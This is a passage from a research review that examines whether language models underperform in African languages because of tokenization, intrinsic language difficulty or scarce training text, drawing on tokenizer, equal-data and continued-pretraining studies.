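| Learned splits | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Learned splits matched real word parts more closely but improved the average prediction score by only about 1.5%. In Zulu, the model scored 50 on a measure of how well a method finds the boundaries between word parts, and BPE scored 42. In Xhosa, another standard tokenizer had a better prediction score (1.25) than the learned splits.

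South Ndebele is a close relative of Zulu but had a seventh as much training text in this study. With BPE, its score was 0.17 worse than Zulu's, more than eight times the average gain from learned splits. The two languages had different test texts, so this is only a rough sign that the amount of training text mattered more than how words were split.

Al Kautsar and Koto trained two models on the same Wikipedia text in 13 languages, eight of them African. The first used one shared tokenizer, while the second used a separate tokenizer for each language and gave words with the same meaning, such as "eat" and Hausa *ci*, the same internal representation. The second model had lower average fertility (1.57, compared with 1.89) and a higher average F1 score on four sets of classification tests (63.2, compared with 62.2). Shorter sequences may not explain even this small gain, because the second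 model also had labels for each language, a different learning rate, and word matches from Google Translate.

### When more tokens help

Extra tokens do not seem to be harmful in themselves, because splitting words more finely does not always lower accuracy. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, trained small models to find names in Amharic and Hausa news text, varying the BPE vocabulary while keeping the number of parameters the same. In Amharic, F1 rose by 7.7 points when the tokenizer used about twice as many tokens per word, but the gain disappeared at 2.4 times as many. In Hausa, every increase lowered the score, by up to 10.7 points.

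Script is a plausible reason. Each Ge'ez character combines a consonant with a vowel, so related words can look different. The Amharic words *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") share the root s-b-r, but in Ge'ez script only their first characters match. No tokenizer that cuts text into consecutive pieces can isolate that root, however large its vocabulary. Writing Amharic in Latin letters would expose the consonants, but vowels would still separate them, so the difficulty comes partly from the script and partly from the grammar.

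Antall and Saha therefore built a tokenizer that gives each root its own token. It beat BPE by 9.1 points, but only 4.9 of those points came from using the real roots, because the tokenizer still beat BPE by 4.3 points when they assigned roots to words at random. In a second version of the experiment, with new code and a different method of finding roots, real roots beat random ones by 4.7 points, but the total gain over BPE was only 1.3 points and could have been chance.

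The way the program labels a word with several tokens mattered even more. It can use the first token or the average of all of them. In the first version of the experiment, the root-based tokenizers did slightly worse than BPE when the program used the first token, and 7 to 9 points better when it used the average. In two larger, pretrained models, the choice made less than a point of difference. The smaller models had only one or two million parameters and 1,750 training sentences for Amharic, so the size of the effects may not carry over to chatbots.

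Developers could also do without a fixed tokenizer. Byte-level models read bytes directly, and adaptive methods let the model learn how to group them. According to Shani and colleagues, such models reduce some of the differences between languages, but a language that needs more bytes for the same content still produces longer sequences. There is little evidence on African languages. Lundin and colleagues note that two recent adaptive methods, MAGNET and FlexiTokens, remain mostly untested on African languages with little text. In the Nguni experiment, models that read single characters did slightly worse than models that used BPE.

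### Complexity or design

KinyaBERT got better results than BPE models from the same Kinyarwanda text, so part of the loss under BPE comes from the tokenizer's design and is avoidable. Grammar still affects how much harm a poor tokenizer does. BPE hides the root of an Amharic verb, but it has no comparable effect on a Yoruba verb with only one form. In such cases, complex grammar lowers accuracy only in combination with the tokenizer's design.

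None of these experiments included English, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between English and African languages is due to tokenizers. If KinyaBERT's method improved results in English by as much as in Kinyarwanda, the gap would stay the same. Newer commercial models don't resolve this, because developers tend to improve the tokenizer and the data together. Llama 4 has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3.1, but Meta also trained it on ten times as many tokens of multilingual text as Llama 3, so its higher scores in African languages cannot be attributed to the tokenizer alone.

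## Training models on equal amounts of text in different languages

Researchers can train a separate model from scratch in each language, using the same design and equal amounts of text. If the models still predict Zulu worse than English, a shortage of text can't be the reason. Training on one language at a time also rules out transfer, which made the comparison of Zulu with Yoruba hard to interpret. This is the most direct test of intrinsic difficulty, but the results still depend on how researchers define an equal amount of text and how they compare predictions in different languages.

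### What to make equal

Researchers can equalise bytes, tokens or content, and the choice can favour one language over another.

- **Bytes.** Amharic needs 1.72 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so with equal bytes its model would have much less content to learn from.
- **Tokens.** A language gets less content if its tokenizer splits sentences into many pieces, and the amount changes whenever someone changes the tokenizer.
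- **Content.** Each model reads the same sentences in translation, or different texts whose sizes the researcher has adjusted by the byte premium (the number of bytes a language needs relative to English).

Training on equal content gives each model the same information about the world, which seems fairest, but the amount of text can still differ. Poelman and colleagues point out that word formation is one of the things that make a text longer. Zulu needs 16% more bytes than English for the same content, although both use the Latin alphabet, so the Zulu model trains on more bytes. If it does as well as the English model, Zulu may be just as easy to learn, or it may be harder per byte and the extra bytes made up for it.

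The choice matters little for Zulu. On a learning curve with an exponent β of 0.3, 16% more text reduces the excess loss by about 4%. For Amharic, the adjustment would reduce it by about 15%.

### Comparing predictions between languages

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a sentence contains. Suppose two models each need 60 bits to predict translations of the same sentence. The tokenizer for one language splits the sentence into 10 tokens, at 6 bits each, which gives a perplexity of 2⁶, or 64. The other tokenizer splits it into 15 tokens, at 4 bits each, which gives a perplexity of 16. The second model looks four times better, though both predicted the same content equally well.

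Translated text solves this problem, because researchers can compare the total information needed for the whole sentence:

I = −Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

Cotterell and colleagues divided this total by the number of characters in the English version. The divisor is the same for every language, so the number of tokens or letters in a language's own version doesn't affect its rank.

A translator can often express the same meaning in several ways, some more predictable than others. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) gives the invented example of a Spanish question with a perplexity of 20. It can be translated into English as "Do you know how to play chess", with a perplexity of 22, or "Can you play chess", with a perplexity of 18. Spanish looks easier than English with the first translation and harder with the second.

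The two researchers conclude that no current measure is comparable across all languages. I think that is too pessimistic for large test sets, since accidents of wording should mostly cancel out over thousands of sentences. Consistent differences between languages would remain, however. In Yoruba, *ó lọ* means "he or she went", so a translator into English has to add a gender that the Yoruba doesn't specify. An English model then has slightly more to predict, even if English is no harder to learn.

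### Changing views from 2018 to 2020

The early studies disagreed about whether rich word formation makes a language harder to predict.

| Study | Languages | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cotterell and colleagues (2018) | 21, in translated parliamentary speeches | Languages with more inflection are harder |
| Gerz and colleagues (2018) | 50 | Agglutinative languages are harder than fusional ones |
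| *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) | 69 from 13 families, in Bible translations | Simple statistics of the text predict difficulty better than grammar does |
| Park and colleagues (2020) | 92, in Bibles aligned verse by verse | Inflection matters, but less with better word splitting |

Gerz's team trained on different numbers of tokens in each language, so its result could have reflected the amount of data. Arnett and Bergen reanalysed the results with the number of training tokens in the regression, and the type of word formation still helped predict perplexity (p = 0.004).

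The 2019 study weakens the case for the particular grammatical measure that Cotterell and colleagues used, but it doesn't show that word formation is irrelevant. One of the simple statistics that predicted difficulty was the number of different words in the text. A language with many forms of each verb will also have many different words in its translation of the Bible, so this number partly measures word formation.

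### Equal numbers of tokens

Arnett and Bergen then studied 1,989 small models that Chang's group had trained in 2023. Each model learned one of 252 languages from 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. The models had between 4.6 million and 29.5 million parameters, and each language had up to 12 models.

Agglutinative languages had higher perplexities than fusional ones, even after the regression accounted for model size and the number of training tokens. Unequal tokenization probably doesn't explain this. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average for the same FLORES sentences, so each token carried slightly less information, which should have lowered their perplexities.

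The evidence for the gap is much weaker when the regression includes language family. The test statistic for the type of word formation falls from 28.8 to 3.3 (p = 0.02). (Arnett and Bergen label the statistic chi-squared, but this p-value fits an F statistic.) The regression also treats the 1,989 models as independent, although up to 12 come from the same language. The effect might not be significant in an analysis that accounted for both this and language family.

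The effects of language family and word formation are hard to separate. Arnett and Bergen note that most of the world's fusional languages are Indo-European, as are all 11 in a smaller sample they built for another test. Comparing agglutinative with fusional languages therefore largely means comparing non-Indo-European languages with Indo-European ones. Indo-European languages may also have cleaner text or tokenizers that suit them better.

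### Whether the tokenizer's cuts explain the gap

Arnett and Bergen used the smaller sample of 22 languages to test whether tokenizers split agglutinative words in worse places. For each word, they checked whether the tokenizer split it at one known boundary between word parts. For example, "books" passes if it is split into *book* and *s*, but not if it is split into *boo* and *ks*. They left out words that the tokenizer kept whole.

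The average score was 66.3% for agglutinative languages and 53.3% for fusional ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Arnett and Bergen report p = 0.008 for the difference, but recalculating from the individual scores they print gives about 0.07, so the difference is less certain than they report. Zulu, the only African language in the sample, scored 54.1%, close to the fusional average. Scores also did not correlate significantly with perplexity, though that comparison used only 15 data points.

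Poelman and colleagues show that the score has a serious weakness. A tokenizer that splits "gathered" into eight single letters gets a perfect score, because one of its cuts falls between *gather* and *ed*. The score also ignores boundaries between suffixes, which matter most in agglutinative languages. In Finnish words with at least three parts, a tokenizer cut at 37% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 20% of the others. In Hungarian, the figures were 71% and 44%.

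When Poelman's team checked every boundary and also penalised unnecessary cuts, neither agglutinative nor fusional languages consistently scored higher. Finnish scored 25 out of 100 and Hungarian 56, while the fusional languages ranged from 16 for Portuguese to 43 for Swedish. Misplaced cuts may still harm some agglutinative languages, but these results give no reason to think such cuts cause a general gap.

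### Equal content in the Goldfish models

For *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained 1,154 small models in 350 languages. To make the amount of content more equal across languages, they adjusted the amount of text by each language's byte premium, which is how many bytes it needs, relative to English, to express the same content. They trained each model on its text ten times. The table shows how English models trained on different amounts of text continued the words "Goldfish are".

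| Text, in English-equivalent size | Languages | Approximate English tokens | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 350 | 1 million | "a few years of the most of the most" |
| 10 MB | 288 | 2 million | "a great way to the best way" |
| 100 MB | 166 | 20 million | "a great way to get your fish in the wild." |
| 1 GB | 83 | 200 million | "a species of fish that are found in the sea." |

The model trained on 5 megabytes of text had about as much as MADLAD-400 contains for Wolof. A model trained on so little text can barely form a sentence, even in English.

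Arnett and Bergen compared Goldfish models in agglutinative and fusional languages. The average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones. The difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.077), and they concluded that the performance gap had disappeared. In an early version of their paper, they stated that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its type of word formation. In the published abstract, they concluded slightly more narrowly that particular types are "not intrinsically advantaged or disadvantaged".

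These perplexities are probably total losses over half a sentence. Chang and colleagues evaluated the Goldfish models by the total loss on the second half of each FLORES sentence, given the first half. Their averages range from 77 to 131, close to the figures that Arnett and Bergen report. If both papers use the same measure, the models needed about 8% more information to predict the same content in agglutinative languages. Using total loss would also avoid the problem of comparing perplexity per token.

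Chang and colleagues warn that the models aren't perfectly comparable, because some languages have cleaner text or a wider range of genres. The models did well on a test of basic grammar but averaged 28.2% on Belebele, barely above guessing. Equal-data experiments of this size can therefore measure how well models learn a language but not how well they reason in it, so they do little to explain chatbots' test scores.

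### Why the non-significant gap is not equality

The 10.99-point difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the gap is zero. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 23 points, so the results are compatible with no gap or with one twice as large as the gap observed.

Arnett and Bergen report a t-value of 1.180 with about 137 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.077, but that t-value corresponds to p = 0.24. One digit is probably wrong, since a t-value of 1.780 would give 0.077. The published version contains the same error, and Poelman and colleagues quote the figures from it. If the t-value is right and the p-value is wrong, the interval is even wider, from about −7 to 29.

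To support a claim of equality, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. A limit of 5% of the fusional average, for example, would be 6.6 points. The interval for the Goldfish results extends far beyond that, so the results can't establish equality.

Nor do they show that adjusting the amount of text reduced the gap. Poelman and colleagues object that Arnett and Bergen found a significant gap in one set of models and a non-significant one in another, but never tested whether the gaps differed. If the p-value had gone from 0.04 to 0.06, the same reasoning would have counted a trivial change as a full explanation. Many other things changed between the two comparisons as well:

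| | Token-matched models | Goldfish models |
|---|---|---|
| Languages Arnett and Bergen analysed | 252 | 154 reported, 149 with usable labels |
| What was equal | Tokens | Content, estimated from byte premiums |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | Up to 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Text used to build the tokenizer | 10,000 lines | Up to 100 MB |
| Largest model | 29.5 million parameters | 125 million parameters |
| Test text | 500,000 unseen tokens per language | Probably FLORES translations |

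If the gap really did shrink, a rough calculation suggests that the new tokenizers, languages or test texts probably contributed more than the adjustment for content. When Chang's group matched tokens in 2023, agglutinative languages received about 3% less content than fusional ones, because their sentences were 3.5% longer in tokens. With β = 0.3, a shortage of that size would raise the excess loss by about 1%.

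The Goldfish averages also depend on a few extreme values. Poelman and colleagues found four scores above 300, three of them for agglutinative languages, while most languages scored between 110 and 140. If these four scores had been 125, the gap between the averages would be less than 8 points instead of 11. But extreme values make the averages less certain, so the smaller gap could be statistically clearer without them.

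Poelman's team proposes a better experiment, in which researchers would train two models for each language with the same design, tokenizer and test text. One would get 10 megabytes of text and the other 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium. If content explains the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages, that gap should be smaller for the second group of models. Researchers could test that change directly because each language would serve as its own control.

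Despite the criticism, *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* still attributes the gap to encoding efficiency instead of word formation. It cites both papers, but cites Poelman and colleagues only for their point that word formation varies by degree. I think the Goldfish results make a large average penalty for agglutinative languages unlikely, but don't rule out a modest one.

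### A measure based on neighbouring tokens

Poelman and colleagues argue that sorting languages into fusional and agglutinative types is too coarse, and propose measuring how many different tokens can follow or precede a given token within a word. They reason that a model's task is harder when many continuations are possible and about equally likely. In translated European parliamentary text, the average number of such neighbours was 2.1 in English, 4.0 in German, 6.7 in Hungarian and 7.1 in Finnish. Lithuanian, a fusional language, had almost the same value as Estonian, an agglutinative one (6.26 against 6.27).

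They also calculated how evenly the possible neighbours occur, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that all are equally likely. On web text, the results for some languages were these:

| Language | Average number of neighbours | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.7 | 33.2 |
| Afrikaans | 6.8 | 37.5 |
| Amharic | 9.2 | 41.1 |
| Italian | 8.7 | 41.7 |
| Czech | 10.4 | 41.7 |

On this measure, Amharic is close to Italian and Czech, so it should not be unusually hard to predict. But the measure depends on the tokenizer as well as the language, and the web texts are not translations of each other. Values for the same language can also differ greatly between collections. English, for example, has 2.1 neighbours in parliamentary text and 5.7 on the web. Poelman's team did not test whether these numbers predict the losses of trained models, so the idea that they explain the gap is still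 a hypothesis.

### African languages in the samples

The most detailed of these studies include few African languages. Cotterell and colleagues used only European languages. Zulu is the only African language among the 22 in Arnett and Bergen's test of word boundaries. Poelman's team used web text in 63 languages, including Afrikaans, Amharic and Somali as well as Standard Arabic, but had no African languages in its parliamentary text or its check of every word boundary.

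Arnett and Bergen do not list the 154 languages in their Goldfish comparison or give separate results for African languages. An average over agglutinative languages may be a poor guide to Zulu, because it includes languages as different as Turkish, Japanese and Basque, and harder languages could offset easier ones.

A study of African languages could begin with the Goldfish models, because Chang and colleagues have published scores for each language. Six of the eight languages described earlier appear to have enough text in MADLAD-400 for a comparison at 100 megabytes: Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Hausa, Amharic, Zulu and Yoruba. Adding Wolof would mean cutting every language to about 5 megabytes. Models trained on so little text write so badly that differences between languages may be a poor guide to larger models.

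### Evidence that languages differ

Two much larger studies suggest that languages do differ in ways that affect prediction. Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, trained a simple model on more than 6,500 documents in 2,069 languages and estimated how unpredictable each would remain with unlimited training. Languages that were less predictable than others in one collection also tended to be less predictable in another, which should not happen if all languages were equally complex.

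A language can be hard to predict but easy to learn. Lottery numbers, for example, are impossible to predict, but it takes little experience to learn that they are all equally likely. In their follow-up, Koplenig and Wolfer therefore measured how quickly predictions improve with more text. For each of 3,853 documents, they fitted a curve with one parameter for the unpredictability that remains after learning and another for the speed of learning. Earlier work on the same collection had found that less predictable documents tended to be faster to learn.

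To check that differences between texts hadn't caused their result, they also used 5,000 New Testament verses in 504 languages and 15,000 Old Testament verses in 138. They divided the verses into ten parts, tested each model on one part, and added the others to its training text one at a time. If large amounts of extra text kept improving the predictions, they counted the language as harder to learn. In both sets of texts, languages with more speakers tended to be harder to learn, even after they allowed for language family and location.

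This is evidence that some languages are harder for models to learn than others, but the Bible is a small and unusual sample. A language that is hard to learn from 5,000 verses may be no harder than others when the model trains on a billion words.

Bentz, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages* (2022), which came out before both of Koplenig's studies. They applied 28 measures of complexity to texts in 80 languages and found differences in word formation and sentence structure. But when they considered all 28 measures together, the languages were almost indistinguishable in overall complexity.

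These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Koplenig and colleagues compared languages on a single quantity, while Bentz and colleagues tested whether languages differed across whole sets of measurements. Languages can differ consistently in predictability even if no language is more complex on most measures. Overall complexity matters less for training a model than whatever affects the loss. Bentz's result has the same limitation as the Goldfish result, because failing to find a difference between languages doesn't prove that they are equal.

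### How much harder a language would have to be

The learning curve from the first section helps to compare the possible effects of difficulty and data. The excess loss on that curve is B/D^β, so a language whose B is r times as high as another's needs r^(1/β) times as much text to reach the same loss. With β = 0.3, a language whose B is 20% higher needs

1.2^(1/0.3) ≈ 1.8 times as much text.

Swahili has about 480 times as much text as Wolof in the figures from Ojo and colleagues. For difficulty alone to create as large a gap in excess loss as this difference in data, B would have to be 480^0.3 (about 6.4) times as high in the harder language.

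The table gives the same calculation for other pairs, using the amounts of text in MADLAD-400.

| Pair | Ratio of text | Ratio of B with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| English and Swahili | 3,750 | 11.8 |
| Swahili and Wolof | 480 | 6.4 |
| Swahili and Zulu | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Swahili and Kinyarwanda | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Zulu and Yoruba | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The Goldfish results give a rough idea of how large a difference in B is realistic. Suppose that their scores measure total loss and that half of it is excess, which training could still remove. The 8% gap between agglutinative and fusional languages would then correspond to a B about 17% higher, and the agglutinative languages would need 1.7 times as much text. If only a quarter of the loss is excess, B would be 33% higher and they would need 2.6 times as much. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval, with a quarter of the loss as excess,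 they would need about six times as much. These multiples are all far below 480, though a single language could differ from the average of its type by much more.

These calculations assume that the two languages have the same floor and the same β, that their text is equally clean and varied, and that neither benefits from related languages. They also concern loss, which need not be proportional to accuracy on a test. The value of 0.3 is itself an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

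| β | Extra text needed if B is 20% higher | Ratio of B that matches Swahili and Wolof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (fitted to Swahili by Longpre and colleagues) | 2.0 times | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 1.8 times | 6.4 |
| 0.41 (fitted to English by Longpre and colleagues) | 1.6 times | 12.6 |

The assumption of a common β is the most doubtful, since Koplenig and Wolfer found that the shape of the curve differs between languages. If β were 0.30 in one language and 0.28 in another, with the same B, the excess loss in the second language would be 32% higher than in the first after 1 million tokens and 51% higher after 1 billion. Excess loss would keep shrinking in both languages, but the ratio between them would keep growing.

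Under any of these values, a difference in the amount of text as large as the one between Swahili and Wolof would outweigh a modest difference in difficulty. But Zulu and Yoruba have such similar amounts of text that a B only 20% higher in one of them would have about nine times the effect of the difference in text.

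## Adding African-language text and seeing what changes

A researcher can test the scarcity explanation by training an existing model on more Zulu text and checking whether its Zulu improves. Zulu grammar stays the same, so it can't be the cause of any improvement. The usual method is continued pretraining, in which a trained model keeps learning to predict text, now in the target languages.

### What has to stay the same

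A model may improve in Zulu after training on Zulu text because it got more training of any kind, or because it practiced a type of question. A fair test therefore trains two copies of the same base model with equal computing, one on Zulu text and the other on different text.

A check that takes less compute is to test the trained model in languages that the new text leaves out. If the new text includes Zulu but not Wolof, and only Zulu improves, extra training in general is unlikely to be the reason.

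### AfriqueLLM

The largest experiment of this kind is *AfriqueLLM*. The team collected web text in 20 African languages and balanced it so that the models trained on about a billion tokens of most languages. Swahili had more than enough text, but the team had to repeat the smaller collections several times, and even then Oromo reached only 372 million tokens. The team also added about four billion tokens of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to keep the models from forgetting those languages.

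It also tried several extras:

- a billion tokens each of computer code and maths text
- 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated, covering subjects such as health, history and maths
- 456 million tokens of sentences paired with their translations

The table shows what these did for Gemma 3 12B in the African languages. A program trained to predict human ratings scored the translations.

| Added text | Translation | Maths | MMLU | Inference (AfriXNLI) |
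|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Web text only | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Web text, code, maths and GPT-4.1 translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| All of these and sentence pairs | 65.8 | 29.6 | 48.3 | 43.3 |

Adding web text alone improved translation and inference but not maths or exam knowledge. Maths improved only with the extra data, so that gain is poor evidence about the effect of scarce African-language text. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, adding only code and maths data raised the maths score from 10.7 to 14.7.

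The team concludes that larger models are more sensitive to noisy sentence pairs. Adding these pairs lowers scores by at most 1.3 points on any test, which is too little to give that conclusion much support.

It then trained six models on the third mixture. The African scores below average seven tests, and the English ones leave out translation.

| Model | African languages before | After | Gain | English before | After |
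|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 14.1 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 7.6 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 4.0 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31.5 | 54.9 | 23.4 | – | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 25.6 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 23.3 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

English got worse in four of the five models with results, so the models did not simply become better at everything.

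Training on the same text raised Gemma 3 12B's score by 4 points and Qwen 3 8B's by almost 26. Alibaba's Qwen 3 officially covers few African languages, and Gemma 3 started with much higher scores in them, so Qwen was probably at an earlier stage of learning, when added text helps more. Qwen also had more ability to carry over from English. It solved 86% of the English maths problems before the extra training, and its Zulu score rose from 7% to 35%. Llama solved 54% in English, and its Zulu score rose from 7% to 16%.

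Gains varied by task too. Qwen 3 8B improved by more than 40 points at both intent recognition and translation, but by only 8 at inference. For Gemma 3 12B, translation accounted for three quarters of the average gain. Its scores on the other six tests rose by 1.2 points on average, and its topic classification score fell from 79.2 to 75.1.

The next table gives results for seven of the eight languages described in the first section. (The 20 languages did not include Wolof.)

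| Language | Distinct text (million tokens) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2,916 | 48.7 → 55.0 | 66.8 → 66.3 | 47.3 → 68.2 |
| Amharic | 989 | 29.0 → 47.9 | 59.9 → 60.8 | 34.6 → 61.0 |
| Hausa | 500 | 41.0 → 50.3 | 57.8 → 60.4 | 24.6 → 61.7 |
| Kinyarwanda | 481 | 29.2 → 47.5 | 52.7 → 56.1 | 24.9 → 56.8 |
| Zulu | 350 | 28.9 → 47.0 | 53.7 → 57.5 | 25.8 → 56.4 |
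| Yoruba | 258 | 29.5 → 47.4 | 43.6 → 54.6 | 24.8 → 55.0 |
| Oromo | 93 | 25.8 → 45.3 | 41.4 → 54.5 | 28.4 → 55.1 |

Swahili, which started highest, gained least in all three models. In Qwen 3 8B, its lead over Yoruba shrank from 22.5 points to 13.2 after training on nearly equal amounts of both. Some remaining lead is unsurprising, because Swahili's billion tokens contained no repeats and Qwen's original training data already included Swahili.

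### Languages the new text leaves out

Two studies allow the easier check. In the first, *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens from WURA, a cleaned web collection that covers 16 African languages and four major ones. They tested the resulting model in 11 of those African languages and in five others. The second, part of the *AfriqueLLM* study, uses Qwen 3.5 4B, a newer model.

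| Model and test | Languages in the new text | Languages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lugha-Llama, AfriMMLU | 30.6 → 35.4 | 28.8 → 28.2 |
| Lugha-Llama, AfriXNLI | 35.0 → 40.1 | 33.8 → 33.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, seven tests | 46.0 → 57.1 | 32.3 → 32.0 |

Both studies left Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof out of the added text. Performance in these five languages barely changed, even though the model and its extra training were the same as for the languages that were included.

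*AfriqueLLM* first used five times as much code and maths, which left the average for the five languages at 32.0. It then added text in 30 more African languages, including these five, and their average rose to 48.6, while the average for the original 20 languages stayed at 58.3. The new text contained only 302 million distinct tokens across all 30 languages, 18 million of them in Wolof. The model was trained on this text about five times over, which made training roughly 5% longer.

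Accuracy on maths in Wolof rose from 2.5% to 15.8% after a very small amount of text was added. This is about as close as the research comes to a controlled demonstration that a shortage of text lowers accuracy.

Some languages did not follow the average pattern. The Luganda maths score rose from 11.0% to 20.3% before the model was trained on any of the new Luganda text, perhaps because it had trained on related Bantu languages and the extra maths. Over the same steps, the Wolof maths score fell from 8.4% to 2.5%, so part of its later gain only made up for this drop.

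### Better text or more text

Buzaaba and colleagues also tried replacing 40% of the WURA text with English text from either educational web pages or pages about maths. Each model still read 10 billion tokens. The scores below are averages for African languages. In AfriQA, the model answers African-language questions by finding the answer in English or French passages.

| Training text | AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI | AfriMGSM | AfriQA |
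|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 30.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| WURA only | 33.2 | 38.0 | 5.1 | 34.2 |
| WURA and English educational pages | 34.3 | 37.9 | 5.0 | 30.3 |
| WURA and English maths pages | 33.0 | 38.1 | 5.9 | 37.7 |

The model trained with educational pages did best on AfriMMLU, although its training data included 40% less of WURA. But it beat the model trained on WURA alone by about one point, and did four points worse on AfriQA. English educational text helps with exam questions, which resemble it, but not with every task.

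The English educational pages might help because English keeps the model from forgetting what it knew, or because of what the pages are about. To find out, the team had GPT-4o translate a sample of the pages into Swahili, producing 190 million tokens. They trained four copies of the model on a billion tokens each and tested them on AfriMMLU.

| Training text | Swahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili web text | 41.0 | 64.4 |
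| 60% Swahili web text, 40% educational pages in English | 42.6 | 66.6 |
| 60% Swahili web text, 40% educational pages in Swahili | 46.0 | 65.4 |
| Educational pages in Swahili only | 43.8 | 66.2 |

The translated pages helped more than the English originals, so the benefit does not depend on the text being English. Buzaaba and colleagues conclude that content matters most, and that Swahili web text is both scarcer and lower in quality than English web text.

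The first and last rows are the most useful for this debate because both models were trained on a billion tokens of Swahili, yet the one trained on educational pages scored 2.8 points higher. Its billion tokens consisted of the same 190 million repeated about five times. Mixing the educational pages with web text gave the best score, perhaps because the mixture was more varied.

The differences are small, though. On the 500-question test, the best model answered 25 more questions correctly than the model trained on web text, and 17 more than the one with English pages. A second run with a different sample could easily change the order of the middle rows. Buzaaba and colleagues also warn that many AfriMMLU questions contain symbols and names that look the same in every language, which may let a model guess from English knowledge.

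If the result holds, token counts overstate how much a model can learn from African-language web text. Some of the difficulty that seems to come from a language itself could come from text that is narrower in range or lower in quality.

### Training on a few hundred questions

Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than continued pretraining, because it trains the model on a particular task using examples with answers. Alhanai and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 versions of Llama 3 70B in 11 African languages, using translated questions from either Winogrande or the college medicine section of MMLU. The table shows the average gains, in points, for models trained and tested in the same language.

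| Test | Trained on college medicine | Trained on Winogrande |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| Belebele | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Virology | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The size of the gain depended on the subject of the questions. Adding college medicine questions raised clinical knowledge scores by 17.4 points, while adding Winogrande questions raised them by 1.2.

To study quality, the team asked GPT-4o to rate how much each question would help a model improve on the target test. In the comparison of college medicine with clinical knowledge, training on the best-rated third gave scores 5.4 points higher than training on the worst-rated third. Doubling the number of questions from 33 to 66 added 2.3 points. Because GPT-4o rated usefulness for a particular test, a high rating may mean that a question covers the right subject rather than that it is well written, and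 the experiment cannot separate the two.

With so few questions, most of the gain probably came from practice in answering or from making better use of what the model already knew. The untrained models had trouble answering. Llama 3 8B scored the same 50.4% on Winogrande in nine of the 11 languages, as it would if it nearly always chose the same option.

Training in a different language is a useful comparison because it gives the model the same practice without any text in the test language. It produced about half the gain of training in the test language.

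*English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference with more data. The researchers fine-tuned five small models on English examples, either alone or with translations into Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili, using 10,000 maths problems per language. Adding the test language raised maths scores by a median of 8.4 points over English alone, while adding a different language raised them by 1.6. On a second task, writing correct commands for other software, the gains were 9.3 and 3.4 points. These figures combine all the languages, so the gains for Swahili may differ.

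### Models that got worse

Adding African-language text does not always help. AfroBench includes two models made by training Llama 3 8B further. AfroLLaMa was trained on extra text in Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu, Yoruba, Hausa and English, and LLaMaX on extra text in 100 languages. The table gives some of the scores from Ojo and colleagues.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | AfroLLaMa | LLaMaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 28.6 | 19.3 | 30.0 |
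| Labelling parts of speech | 48.5 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Finding names | 22.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Restoring accents | 26.1 | 5.2 | 49.4 |
| Translating into English or French | 27.7 | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| Inference, reading, science and MMLU (average) | 30.6 | 30.8 | 34.7 |

AfroLLaMa scored nine points below its base model, and LLaMaX gained only 1.4. The scores of 0.0 probably mean that the scoring program could not read the format of the replies, since even a model that called every word a noun would get some right. The name-finding test, for instance, requires the model to separate names with a dollar sign. Without that test, LLaMaX's average gain would be 3.0 points. On the four tests in the last row, where the model only has to choose an answer, AfroLLaMa did as well as its base model.

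Format problems can explain only part of AfroLLaMa's poor results. Buzaaba and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, which usually fixes such problems, but AfroLLaMa still scored 36.4 on MMLU in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer version of its base model, scored 61.4. African grammar can't have lowered the English score, so the additional training must have damaged the model.

AfroLLaMa did learn something from the text. On AfriXNLI, it averaged 40.4 in the five African languages it was trained on, compared with 34.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the other 11 languages, it averaged 33.3, the score expected from guessing. AfroLLaMa never trained on most AfroBench languages, so its overall average mainly reflects how much the added training hurt its performance in those languages.

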